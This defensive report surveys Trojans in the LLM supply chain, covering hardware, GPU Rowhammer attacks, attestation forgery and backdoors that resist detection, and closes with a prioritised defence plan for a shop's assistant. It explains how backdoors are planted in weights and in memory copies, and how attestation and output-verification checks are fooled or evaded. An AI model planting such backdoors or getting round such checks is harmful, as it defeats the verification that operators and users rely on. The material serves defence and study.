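The circuit passed an automated inspection of its design, and 50,000 to 100,000 random simulated inputs never activated it. The simulation is weak evidence of stealth because random inputs are unlikely to activate any Trojan with a rare trigger.

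### How far the result generalises

The attacker needs control of both the model and the chip. This is realistic when a company gives its model to a supplier and receives a finished device with the model installed, as can happen with cameras, vehicles or industrial equipment. It is much less realistic when a developer downloads a model from one organisation and runs it on a standard GPU from another, because the two organisations would have to cooperate or one attacker would have to compromise both.

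The circuit also depends on particular positions in a particular model. A customer could remove the edit that produces the malicious reply by replacing the supplier's weights with their own copy, unless the supplier has fixed the weights in the chip or can alter them again during loading.

The reported size of the circuit needs similar caution. When Amgain and colleagues added their Trojan to an FPGA design, the design used 4 more logic cells, 6 more flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit) and 0.07% more power. But that design runs a model with 260,000 weights. The smallest model they attacked, GPT-2-XL, has 1.5 billion, almost 6,000 times as many. The Trojan might need little extra logic on a larger accelerator, since the number of comparisons stays the same, but the researchers haven't measured this.

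The figures also compare two complete designs, each with about 233,000 logic cells. The design software arranges the circuits slightly differently each time, so a difference of four cells isn't an exact measure of the Trojan's size. The power figure is the software's estimate.

The researchers confirmed in simulation that the circuit overwrites the right numbers, but the simulation didn't test whether the altered chip makes an LLM write the attacker's reply. The success rates for Qwen and Llama presumably came from software that imitated the circuit, since the FPGA design is for a far smaller model. A demonstration on a physical chip running one of those models would be much stronger evidence.

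Neither paper tried to find the Trojan by measuring a physical chip's power use or electromagnetic signals. The HAMLOCK paper argues that the Trojan would change these too little to stand out from the normal differences between chips. That may be true, but neither paper tested it.

HAMLOCK excludes general-purpose GPUs, such as those in data centres, and the LLM paper didn't test them. A fixed circuit would probably be harder to use in a GPU, because the serving engine and its libraries determine where the model's numbers go, and an update can change that. A manufacturer that controls both the chip and its driver could get around this. Smith and Ingram list hardware Trojans in GPUs as a way to corrupt models or extract information, but they cite earlier research rather than an incident.

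### Faults in genuine memory chips

An attacker can also alter a model on a chip that hasn't been tampered with by using Rowhammer, in which repeated access to memory flips nearby bits. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to do this on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's A6000. They found only eight flips in the parts of memory they tested, but a single flip reduced the accuracy of each of five image models by 56% to 80%.

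One bit can do so much damage because many models store weights in a 16-bit format in which five bits hold an exponent. Changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies an ordinary weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, which can overwhelm the rest of the calculation.

The attacker had to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, and error correction had to be off. Some cloud companies leave it off because it uses about 6% of the memory and can slow the GPU by up to 10%.

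Three attacks published in 2026 went further and took over the host. Two of them, GDDRHammer and GeForge, required the machine's IOMMU to be off. The IOMMU is hardware that restricts which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* reports that GeForge caused 1,171 bit flips on the RTX 3060, an ordinary gaming card.

The third attack, *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), works even with the IOMMU on. It exploits the page tables, which record what part of the GPU's memory each program may use. These tables are in the GPU's own memory, so bit flips can corrupt them. The attacker's program flips a bit in its own entry so that the entry points to another page table. It can then rewrite that table to access all of the GPU's memory.

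With this access, the researchers copied an LLM's weights. They also changed one instruction in a library that performs matrix calculations, which reduced the accuracy of image models from as much as 80% to zero. The weights were unchanged, so checking them would not have revealed the cause. The researchers then corrupted data that NVIDIA's driver trusts and gained full administrator rights on the host.

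NVIDIA had advised customers to turn on error correction, which stopped all of these attacks. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) got past it on the A6000 by causing thousands of times more bit flips. For each 16 bytes of data, the GPU can correct one wrong bit and detect two. Three wrong bits can look like one, and the GPU then changes a fourth bit while trying to correct the data. Even when it detects an error, the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds, long enough for the attacker's program to use the corrupted page table.

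| Attack | What it achieved | Protection that had to be off |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | Ruined a model's accuracy | Error correction |
| GDDRHammer, GeForge | Took control of the host | Error correction and IOMMU |
| GPUBreach | Took control of the host and copied LLM weights | Error correction |
| GPUThor, using two flips | Took control of the host | IOMMU |
| GPUThor, using three flips | Took control of the host | None |

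The last of these is the most worrying but the hardest to repeat. With error correction on, the researchers found only one suitable group of three flips, compared with 26 suitable pairs. Finding usable flips took about four days, and the attack then took less than two minutes.

These attacks don't yet threaten most large LLM services. GPUThor worked on all four workstation cards that Lin and colleagues tested from one NVIDIA generation, but it caused no bit flips on the newer cards they tried or on the A30, a server GPU that uses a different type of memory, HBM. The most powerful data-centre GPUs also use HBM. The team cautions that more sophisticated patterns might work on the other cards.

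NVIDIA issued a security notice about GPUThor on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among researchers, told its members that the attack had no CVE number. A developer who relies on a vulnerability scanner that searches by CVE number could therefore miss it.

### Why a fault is not a Trojan

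A memory chip that is vulnerable to Rowhammer fails the third part of the test for a Trojan, because nobody put the weakness there on purpose. The attacker still has to run a program on the GPU to exploit it, so refusing to share a GPU with strangers removes much of the danger. That precaution does not protect against a circuit that the manufacturer has hidden in the chip.

The line is harder to draw when an attacker uses faults to plant a backdoor. Planting one this way is difficult because the attacker can't freely choose which bits to flip. *ROBBIN* (2026) cites a measurement in which only 0.05% of memory cells were vulnerable, and their positions differ from one device to another. One early backdoor design needed 84 specific bit flips in a small image model. Hammering also flips bits the attacker didn't want to change, which can spoil the backdoor.

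*BridgeHammer* (2026) reverses the usual order. The attacker first maps the bit flips that a particular machine's memory can produce, then designs a backdoor using only those. The flips happen after the model has loaded, so the file on disk can remain clean while the copy in memory has a trigger. That copy has become a Behavioural Trojan, because someone deliberately hid a harmful function in a model the victim wanted, but the memory chip is still just faulty.

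### Firmware

Firmware, the software that runs inside a device, sits between the circuits and the driver. Lin and colleagues describe a small processor inside NVIDIA's GPUs that runs trusted firmware to start the GPU, configure it and manage its resources. A Trojan there would be a Code Trojan below the operating system, so a security program on the host might not detect it. Unlike a circuit, firmware can be updated after the chip leaves the factory. An attacker who takes control of the update process could therefore add a Trojan later, but the manufacturer could also remove it without replacing the chip.

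Someone with enough access to a machine can change other data stored on the card too. The GPUThor researchers rewrote a storage area on an A6000 to stop the card from replacing faulty rows of memory. This was harmless on their own card, but it shows that reinstalling a computer's operating system doesn't necessarily return its GPU to a known state.

### The dispute over NVIDIA's H20

The most prominent public accusation about an AI chip concerns the H20, which NVIDIA sells in China. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain the chip's "backdoor security risks". CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* reports that the US government had allowed NVIDIA to resume selling the H20 there about two weeks earlier.

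The regulator's statement, which TRT World quotes, said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips contained mature technology for tracking their location and shutting them down remotely. The statement also mentioned calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, but those calls aren't evidence that the H20 already had such features.

NVIDIA denied the accusation the same day. In August, its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote in NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

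Chinese reports also didn't present the risk as established. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) called the risks "alleged", and an adviser to a Chinese ministry, quoted in CTILS's *Experts* (2025), discussed what would follow if the chips really had them. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that a summons isn't normally a penalty under Chinese law. The summons therefore doesn't imply that the regulator had proved anything.

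The public record of the summons therefore contains an accusation and a denial, but no circuit, firmware or network traffic that outsiders could examine. Both sides also had other interests, since China wanted to depend less on American chips and NVIDIA wanted to sell them. Even a working tracking feature would be a Trojan only if NVIDIA had hidden it from buyers.

No hardware Trojan in an AI accelerator in use has been publicly confirmed. The HAMLOCK paper cites backdoors in military-grade FPGAs and secure-boot modules but acknowledges a lack of widespread incidents involving AI accelerators, even though such incidents would strengthen its case. This absence is only moderately reassuring, because few buyers could detect such a Trojan. But attackers also have much easier options. The October attack on LiteLLM began with an accidentally published key and required no access to a chip's design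 or factory.

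## What do signatures, attestation and repeated tests prove?

A signature identifies who approved a file, attestation identifies the software a machine loaded, and a test shows how a component behaved on the inputs tested. None of these proves the absence of a Trojan, because a malicious component can pass any of them. The October release of LiteLLM, for example, had a valid signature.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it assumes | How a malicious component can have it |
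|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file has the same bytes as an earlier copy | The expected hash came from a trustworthy place | The earlier copy was already malicious |
| Signature | Someone with a particular key approved these bytes | Only the right person can use the key | The signer was dishonest, deceived or hacked |
| Provenance | Which system built the file, and from what | The build system kept an honest record, and somebody reads it | The source was malicious |
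| Bill of materials | What the author says the component contains | The list is complete and true | The Trojan is inside a listed part |
| Attestation | Which software a genuine chip measured | The chip measured correctly and kept its key secret | The measured software is the Trojan |
| Repeated tests | How the component behaved on the tested inputs | The tests resemble real use, and the tester can recognise harm | No test contained the trigger |

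### Hashes and signatures

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, called its hash. Changing a single byte gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A developer who records a model's hash can later tell whether the file has changed. But if an attacker can replace both a file and the hash published beside it, the two will still match.

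A publisher signs a file's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Because a model usually consists of many files, the Model Signing format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) lists the hash of every file in a manifest, which the publisher signs. NVIDIA signs its models this way and points out that users can check the weights, tokenizer and configuration together. If someone redistributes a signed model with a poisoned chat template, the original signature will no longer match. But if a volunteer converts the model to GGUF, the publisher's signature doesn't cover the new file.

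The format works with several kinds of key, according to OpenSSF (2025). One option is Sigstore, a free signing service, which means publishers don't have to guard a key for years. The publisher logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links a temporary key to that account. It also records the signature in a public log, where publishers can look for signatures they didn't make.

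To check a Sigstore signature, a user has to know who should have signed. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* takes the signer's claimed identity and the login provider that verified it. Without that step, an impostor could sign a fake Llama model under their own name and the signature would be valid. An attacker who takes over the publisher's account would still pass this check.

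Sites that distribute models have begun to adopt the signing format. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes how NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle integrated it, and the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) sets out stages for other organisations to follow. The statement in OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* (2025) that published models have no strong assurances of provenance is too sweeping for the sites that now sign, but it probably still holds for many of the adapters and converted models that volunteers upload. Signing also helps only users who verify the signatures, and public figures on how many do so are scarce.

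Even a verified signature covers only the finished files, so a publisher who unknowingly trained a model on poisoned web pages can sign it in good faith. Google (2025) listed datasets among the things it hoped to sign in future.

### Provenance and bills of materials

Provenance is verifiable evidence of who built a component, from what source and by what process. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework maintained under OpenSSF, grades the evidence about how a package was built:

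| Build level | What it requires | What it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of how the package was built | Mistakes, such as releasing the wrong version |
| 2 | A hosted build service that creates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | Builds that can't affect each other, and signing keys that the build's own steps can't reach | Forging the record from inside a build |

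None of these levels requires the source code to be harmless. SLSA also has a separate track for how a project manages its source code, and the highest level there requires a second person to review each change.

A software bill of materials lists the name, version and supplier of each component. An AI bill of materials adds information about the model. CycloneDX, the format OWASP suggests starting with, has fields for a model's architecture, training datasets, intended uses, test results and known limitations. Most of these entries are the author's own statements, which a customer can't easily check. Even an entry that correctly names a web crawl as training data wouldn't reveal 250 poisoned pages in it.

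Bills of materials are more useful after an attack. A company that keeps one for each application can search them for "LiteLLM 1.107.0" and find out within minutes which machines need attention. Google expects signed records about models to automate much of this work.

Most of these measures would have done little to stop the October LiteLLM release. Build Level 3 would have produced an accurate, signed record of a malicious build. That record might have exposed the attack if it listed the look-alike repository and someone compared it with the genuine one, but SLSA doesn't require a complete list of everything a build downloads, even at Level 3. Requiring a second reviewer wouldn't have helped, because the attacker had two engineers' tokens and could switch off the rules.

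An independent rebuild would have had the best chance of detecting the malicious files in LiteLLM. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang include reproducible builds, in which anyone who starts from the same source gets exactly the same bytes, among the defences against supply-chain attacks. A rebuilt LiteLLM would have lacked the malicious files, but that difference would have looked suspicious only if the project's normal releases matched their source, and they didn't.

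A developer whose installer accepted only the hash of an earlier version would also have been safe, but only until they decided to update.

### Attestation of a confidential GPU machine

A customer can't tell from a signed file what a rented machine is running. Attestation is a statement, usually signed by hardware, of which software a machine has loaded. It is part of confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory to keep the host's operating system and administrators from reading it. Intel's version for virtual machines is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Some NVIDIA data-centre GPUs also have a confidential computing mode.

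Suppose the shop wants to run a private model on a rented machine with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU. The process has four steps:

1. The processor measures the virtual machine by hashing its initial contents. As later software loads, the machine can add each new hash h to a running total R by replacing R with H(R ‖ h), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values. The final total depends on every component and on the order in which they loaded. The GPU measures its own firmware.
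2. The shop sends a random number. The processor returns a report containing its measurements and that number, signed with a key whose certificates lead back to Intel. The GPU returns a similar report with certificates that lead back to NVIDIA. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old report.
3. The shop verifies both signatures and compares the measurements with the values it expects. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* shows how to check a virtual machine's firmware against reference values that Google has signed. For the GPU, as *EnclaveX* (2026) explains, the verifier reads the driver and firmware versions from the report and fetches NVIDIA's reference values for them.
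4. If everything matches, the shop sends the key that decrypts its model.

From then on, the machine protects prompts, replies and weights in the processor, in GPU memory and on the connection between them, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show whether it is safe. If the shop builds its virtual machine with a Trojaned LiteLLM, the processor will measure it correctly and the result will match the shop's expected value. The encryption would then hide the Trojan from any security software on the host. A Trojan can also download code after the measurements finish. A result describes the machine only at the time it supplied the evidence, as Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026) caution in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, a draft standard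 from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA.

The customer also relies on parts that outsiders can't fully inspect. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, points out that Google signs its firmware but doesn't publish the source code, so a customer can confirm that the firmware is Google's but not what it does. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026) describes a similar problem with NVIDIA's confidential mode, parts of which are inside the GPU or available only as compiled programs. A hidden circuit, like the one in the split hardware attack, wouldn't appear in a measurement of firmware.

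### How TEE.fail forged the evidence

Attestation fails completely if someone extracts a processor's signing key. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small security company published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts such keys. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is the protected area that confidential computing creates.) *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes placing a small circuit board called an interposer between the processor and a memory module to record data passing between them. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The researchers built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, tweezers and a soldering iron.

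The interposer captures only encrypted data. But Intel's server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always has the same encrypted form. An observer can therefore recognise a repeated value there without being able to decrypt it.

That was enough to reveal a signing key. To make a signature, Intel's software picks a secret one-time number, k, and processes it a few bits at a time. It uses each group of bits to look up an entry in a table. The researchers recorded the encrypted entries as the software filled the table, then watched which ones it read back, which revealed k. The private key d then follows from the standard equation for this type of signature:

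d = (s × k − z) / r (mod n)

Here r and s are the two parts of the signature, z is the hash of the signed message, and n is a public constant. Recording one signature was enough.

With the key, the researchers could sign a report containing any measurements, on any computer. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a GPU in a different machine as their own. Together, these let them run an LLM application that passed both checks without having any of the protections.

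The attacker needs physical access to a machine and control of its operating system, which makes an attack by an outsider on a well-guarded data centre unlikely. But the machine with the interposer can be a different one from the machine the customer is using. A dishonest hosting company could buy one genuine server, extract its key, and forge reports for all its other machines. Services that accept computers from anonymous strangers are even more exposed.

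### The vendors' replies and later fixes

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the product isn't meant to prevent such physical attacks. In its response to two earlier interposer attacks, Intel (2025) wrote that it had explained this limit in 2021 and didn't plan to issue a CVE. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also calls physical attacks out of scope and announces no fix.

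The vendors are right that they had documented the limit, but Chuang and colleagues observe that many customers use these products to avoid trusting whoever operates the machine. Intel indicated to the researchers that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption on current processors, so those processors will always have the weakness.

The later fixes mostly try to establish where a machine is. Every report from an Intel processor includes a certificate that identifies the physical platform. Google now publishes a registry of the platforms in its data centres, so a customer can check whether a report came from one of them. Google also ties each report to a single virtual machine by including a hash of that machine's project, zone and instance number. Flashbots, a blockchain research company, has added the registry check to its verification software.

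The registry works only for Google's machines. Intel has proposed a more general method that would let any hosting company sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. The Ritual engineer considers this the most important development in progress, but wrote that the tools weren't yet available.

Others have tried to tie the GPU to the processor. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks a processor and an NVIDIA H100 or B200 GPU together. The draft by Kostal and colleagues includes a field for whether all parts of a machine are provably connected, which can be "true", "false" or "unknown". A customer who insists on "true" would be harder to fool with a borrowed GPU report. But someone who can forge the processor's report could probably forge its half of that connection too.

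Flashbots acknowledges that a location check also puts the hosting company back in the trusted computing base, because customers depend on the company to keep attackers away from the hardware. Confidential computing was supposed to remove the company from that base. The tradeoff is reasonable for a shop that already trusts Google, but it doesn't much help a customer whose main worry is the hosting company.

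### New ways to fool attestation

Attacks published in 2026 have weakened the evidence further. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer, built from $159 of parts, that can make writes to memory disappear. The processor then reads old data as if it were new, because the encryption keeps the data secret but doesn't show how recent it is. DDRop works at full speed, whereas TEE.fail only observed memory traffic and had to slow the memory down (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

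On Intel TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues used this to change the recorded measurement of a virtual machine they controlled. The processor then signed a report that gave a backdoored machine the measurement of a legitimate one. They didn't need to steal a key, and a stronger memory-protection mode that Intel offers didn't prevent the forgery. An attacker has to visit the server once to install the board but can do the rest remotely.

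XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that needs no physical access. A malicious host changes how the machine routes data, so that AMD's security processor writes its protection table to a device the attacker controls instead of to memory. The start-up checks pass, but the protections are never set up. The host can then read and change the virtual machine's memory or forge valid attestation reports. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covers a second attack, Skyfall, that also exposes data in these machines. A location check doesn't stop a hosting company from using either attack.

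A customer can also receive a genuine report but send secrets to the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden on connections that combine attestation with TLS, the encryption that websites use. An attacker could relay a report from an uncompromised machine while the customer encrypted data for a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The problem affected real products, including the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

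### Comparing independent machines

Testers can also run the same request on two systems that share as little as possible, such as vLLM on an NVIDIA GPU and llama.cpp on a chip from another manufacturer. If one engine or chip contains a Trojan and the request triggers it, the replies should differ, so the tester doesn't have to know in advance what the harm looks like. But a backdoor in the weights will produce the same bad answer on both systems, as will a poisoned chat template that both use.

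Systems that haven't been tampered with can also produce different outputs because of rounding. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't represent 100,000,001. Changing the order to (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. In an LLM, such errors are usually tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when two have almost equal scores, and every later token is then based on different text.

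In September 2025, Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt to one model 1,000 times, with settings that always choose the highest-scoring token, and got 80 different replies. The main cause was that the server processes requests in groups, and the size of the group changes the order of the arithmetic. After he rewrote the relevant routines, all 1,000 replies were identical. This solves the problem for repeated runs on one kind of system, but different chips may still round differently.

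Comparing the systems token by token therefore works better. The verifier feeds the first system's reply into the second and checks whether each token was a plausible choice at that point. *DiFR*, a 2025 paper by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, does this with both systems using the same random seed, which leaves the provider very little freedom over which tokens to return. Within 300 tokens, the method distinguished a model with weights rounded to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly. *TOPLOC*, published the same year by the company Prime Intellect, requires the provider to supply a short fingerprint of the model's internal values, which takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In the paper's tests, this method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision.

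These methods would probably catch a Trojaned engine that changed one digit of an order number, because the new digit would be a very unlikely token. A subtler Trojan could avoid detection by interfering only when the top tokens have almost equal scores, where untampered systems also produce different tokens. The methods can't catch a backdoored model, because they check only that the reply came from the declared weights.

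Customers of a commercial API can often see only the text of the replies. *Model Equality Testing*, by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin (2024), compared samples of replies from 31 commercial Llama services with samples from Meta's published weights. The replies from 11 services had a measurably different distribution. A provider may round the weights to save money, so a difference doesn't prove malice. Will Cai and colleagues (2025) found that subtle model substitutions are hard to detect from text alone. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. If the model's weights are secret, the customer has no independent copy to compare with.

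### How often random tests miss a trigger

Suppose a trigger appears in a fraction p of inputs, and a tester tries n random ones. The chance that every test misses it is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the trigger appears in one input in a million and the tester tries 10,000 inputs, the chance of missing it is 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. The tester would need about three million inputs for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once. But if the application handles a million requests a day, the Trojan will activate about once a day.

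By the same formula, a tester who sees no failures in 10,000 tests can be 95% confident only that the trigger appears in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 inputs. At a million requests a day, that still allows for almost 300 activations daily.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume the tester always recognises a harmful reply. If the tester notices only a fraction d of harmful replies, the chance of missing the Trojan rises to (1 − pd)ⁿ. The test inputs also have to resemble real ones. Public benchmarks contain few requests like those a particular shop receives, and attackers can read the benchmarks.

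A secret trigger is far harder for a tester to find. The trap door that Karger and Schell planted in Multics responded to a single 72-bit key, so a random guess had about a 1 in 5 × 10²¹ chance of matching it. At a billion guesses a second, a tester would need about 100,000 years for an even chance of finding it. By contrast, 10,000 realistic tests would miss a trigger that appears in one request in a thousand only about 0.005% of the time. An attacker who wants innocent users to frequently activate a Trojan therefore has to accept a higher risk of discovery.

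The developer can also keep testing after release by rerunning a random fraction q of real requests on an independent system. If the Trojan activates k times, the chance that the reruns miss every activation is (1 − q)ᵏ, however rare the trigger is. Rerunning 1% of requests would catch at least one of 100 activations about 63% of the time, but would miss a Trojan that activates only once 99% of the time. This method works only if the independent system doesn't have the same Trojan, and it may reveal the harm only after it has happened.

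### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

Another alternative to random tests is to inspect the component itself. Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, shows why reading source code isn't always enough. Thompson built a rigged compiler of the kind that Karger and Schell had proposed. It added a secret password to the Unix login program and copied its own malicious code into new versions of the compiler. After compiling it once, he removed the changes from the source. From then on, the clean source still produced a malicious compiler, which in turn produced a malicious login program.

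In 2005, David A. Wheeler published a detailed study of diverse double-compiling, a way to expose this kind of Trojan. The tester needs the suspect compiler A, its source code s, and a second, independent compiler T. The tester first uses T to compile s, which produces a new compiler X. If A is clean, X and A will contain different machine instructions because different compilers produced them, but they should do the same job because they come from the same source. The tester then uses X to compile s again, which produces Y. If A is clean and can reproduce itself exactly from s, Y will be identical to A, bit for bit, but if A contains a Trojan like Thompson's, Y will differ.

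Compiler T can contain Trojans, as long as none of them affects this test in the same way. The compilation must also be deterministic. Wheeler later applied the method to GCC, one of the most widely used compilers. A match proves that the compiler corresponds to its source. The source may still be malicious, but a reviewer can read it to see everything the compiler does.

A developer can similarly check a converted model by repeating the conversion with the same software and comparing the hashes. This exposes changes a volunteer made to the converted file, but not a Trojan designed to appear during quantization, because the original weights produce the same malicious copy every time.

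The weights are harder to check this way. Repeating the training of a large model takes about as much computation as the first run, and small rounding differences can lead to different weights even when nobody has cheated. Even if the weights matched exactly, the training set would still be far too large for the developer to read.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

For some models, there is mathematical proof that testing can't work. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser, Michael P. Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir, considers a customer who pays someone else to train a classifier. In the first construction, the dishonest trainer starts with an honest classifier f, which answers 0 or 1, and delivers

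f′(x) = 1 − f(x) if x contains a valid signature, and f(x) otherwise.

The trainer can use a private key to hide a signature in small changes to any input. A tester who found an input on which f and f′ differ would have forged a signature. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient program can find such an input by querying the model, however it chooses its queries.

Someone who examines the inside of f′ might notice the part that checks signatures. The second construction avoids this weakness for models trained with random Fourier features, a method that begins by choosing random numbers. The dishonest trainer chooses them from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. No efficient program can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even when given the full model and its training data.

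The second proof assumes that a mathematical problem called continuous learning with errors is hard, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. The trainer must also control the random numbers, so a customer who could supply them and verify their use would block this construction. The proof rules out a scanner that works on every possible model. It doesn't cover LLMs trained in the usual way, so it doesn't show that every LLM backdoor is undetectable, and Microsoft's scanner found most of the backdoors in its tests.

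Andis Draguns and colleagues (2024) applied part of the idea to language models by building cryptographic calculations into a transformer, the design most LLMs use. Even a tester with full access to the weights can't find an input that activates the backdoor. This is a weaker property than undetectability, because an inspector might notice something unusual in the weights.

It is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser and three colleagues use known structure in the correct answers. Suppose the correct answer is a linear function of the input, with no constant term. Then, for any r,

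f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

To get the model's answer for x, which may contain a trigger, the user picks a random r, asks about x + r and r separately, and subtracts the second answer from the first. In the simplest case, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, each question is completely random on its own. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, each estimate is wrong at most 2% of the time. The user can repeat this with new values of r and take the most common answer, which will almost certainly be correct.

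The paper extends the approach to polynomials and some other functions, but the approach always needs such a structure, and nobody knows of one for ordinary language. The nearest equivalent is to paraphrase a prompt before giving it to the model, which may remove a trigger that depends on exact words. Paraphrasing would have done little against Dong and colleagues' best Trojan adapter, which responded to almost every paraphrase of its trigger.

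## How should a developer decide what to trust?

A developer can ask the same four questions about every component, whether it is a small library or a graphics card:

1. What could it do if it were malicious?
2. What evidence is there that it isn't?
3. What limits the damage if that evidence is wrong?
4. How would anyone notice, and how would they recover?

The more damage a component could do, the more effort it deserves. A small library inside a gateway's process needs more attention than a much larger program on a machine with no secrets. It is worth limiting the damage a component can do even when the evidence looks good, because evidence can mislead. For example, the October LiteLLM release had a valid signature.

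### The shop's assistant, part by part

Suppose the shop runs its own assistant, using an open model from Hugging Face and the serving engine vLLM on rented GPUs. A LiteLLM gateway sends requests to that model and holds keys for five backup commercial providers. The assistant can look up and cancel orders in a database. It also has a tool that runs code the model writes, for example to calculate a partial refund.

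| Component | If it were malicious | Evidence that it isn't | What limits the damage | Noticing and recovering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model files | Could run code on loading, or write false answers and harmful tool calls | A data-based format, the publisher's signature, an unchanged chat template | Checks on every tool call | Log replies and rerun a sample on another model; return to the earlier files |
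| Serving engine | Could read and change every prompt and reply | A signed release that others have already inspected | No provider keys or database password on its machine; few permitted outgoing connections | Watch for unexpected connections; rebuild the machine |
| Rented GPUs and their host | Could read or change everything on the machine | Attestation and the hosting company's record | Sending only the data each task needs | Compare replies with another host's; move elsewhere |
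| Gateway | Could steal five keys and alter all traffic | The same as for the engine | A spending limit on each key, a separate machine, few permitted connections | Check providers' bills and logs; revoke the keys and rebuild |
| Order database | Could leak or falsify orders | Widely used software with current fixes | An account that can change only an order's status | Keep an audit log; restore a backup |
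| Code tool | Could run an attacker's commands | None, because every program is new | A virtual machine with no network or keys | Log each program; delete the machine after use |

The code tool has no evidence in its favour, but strong limits make up for that. The shop has to rely mostly on evidence for the rented GPUs, because whoever controls the host can reach everything on it. The components to avoid are those with weak evidence and weak limits. A gateway that updates itself, holds unlimited keys and shares a machine with the application comes close to having both weaknesses.

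The assistant's access to the database should depend on whom it is talking to. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The shop's application would take the customer's identity from the login session and let the cancellation tool change only that customer's orders. Because the model never supplies the identity, neither a prompt injection nor a Trojan in the model can change it.

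### What to do first

One way to rank precautions is to estimate how much loss each prevents per hour of work:

p × L × r / h

Here p is the chance of the attack in a year, L is the loss it would cause, r is the fraction of that loss the precaution prevents, and h is the number of hours the precaution takes.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a Trojan in the gateway has a 2% chance of costing the shop $200,000. If restricting outgoing connections takes eight hours and prevents 80% of the loss, it saves an average of $400 per hour of work. Suppose also that a backdoor in the weights has a 0.1% chance of causing the same loss, and that a 16-hour scan would catch half of such backdoors. The scan saves an average of about $6 per hour. Restricting connections would still come first even if backdoors were ten times as likely.

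The order below is a judgement of this kind, with rough efforts for a small team.

| Action, most worthwhile first | Effort | What it helps prevent | Has the threat appeared outside the laboratory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load only safetensors or GGUF files, with custom code off | Minutes | Code hidden in model files | Yes, though confirmed victims are few |
| Remove network access and keys from the code tool | Hours | Theft by generated code | Researchers have taken over live applications this way |
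| Separate the gateway, cap its keys and restrict its connections | A day | Theft of all five keys | Yes, in both LiteLLM attacks |
| Pin versions and wait before updating | A day | Newly poisoned releases | Yes |
| Tie each order action to the logged-in customer | One or two days | Changes to other people's orders | Yes, through prompt injection |
| List every key and practise replacing them | A day, then regular practice | Long use of stolen keys | Yes |
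| Compare the chat template with the publisher's | Under an hour per model | Hidden instructions | Mostly laboratory, plus one campaign on Hugging Face |
| Scan the weights and rerun some requests elsewhere | Days | Backdoors and altered replies | Mostly laboratory |
| Require attestation from the GPU host | Days or weeks | A dishonest host | Mostly laboratory |

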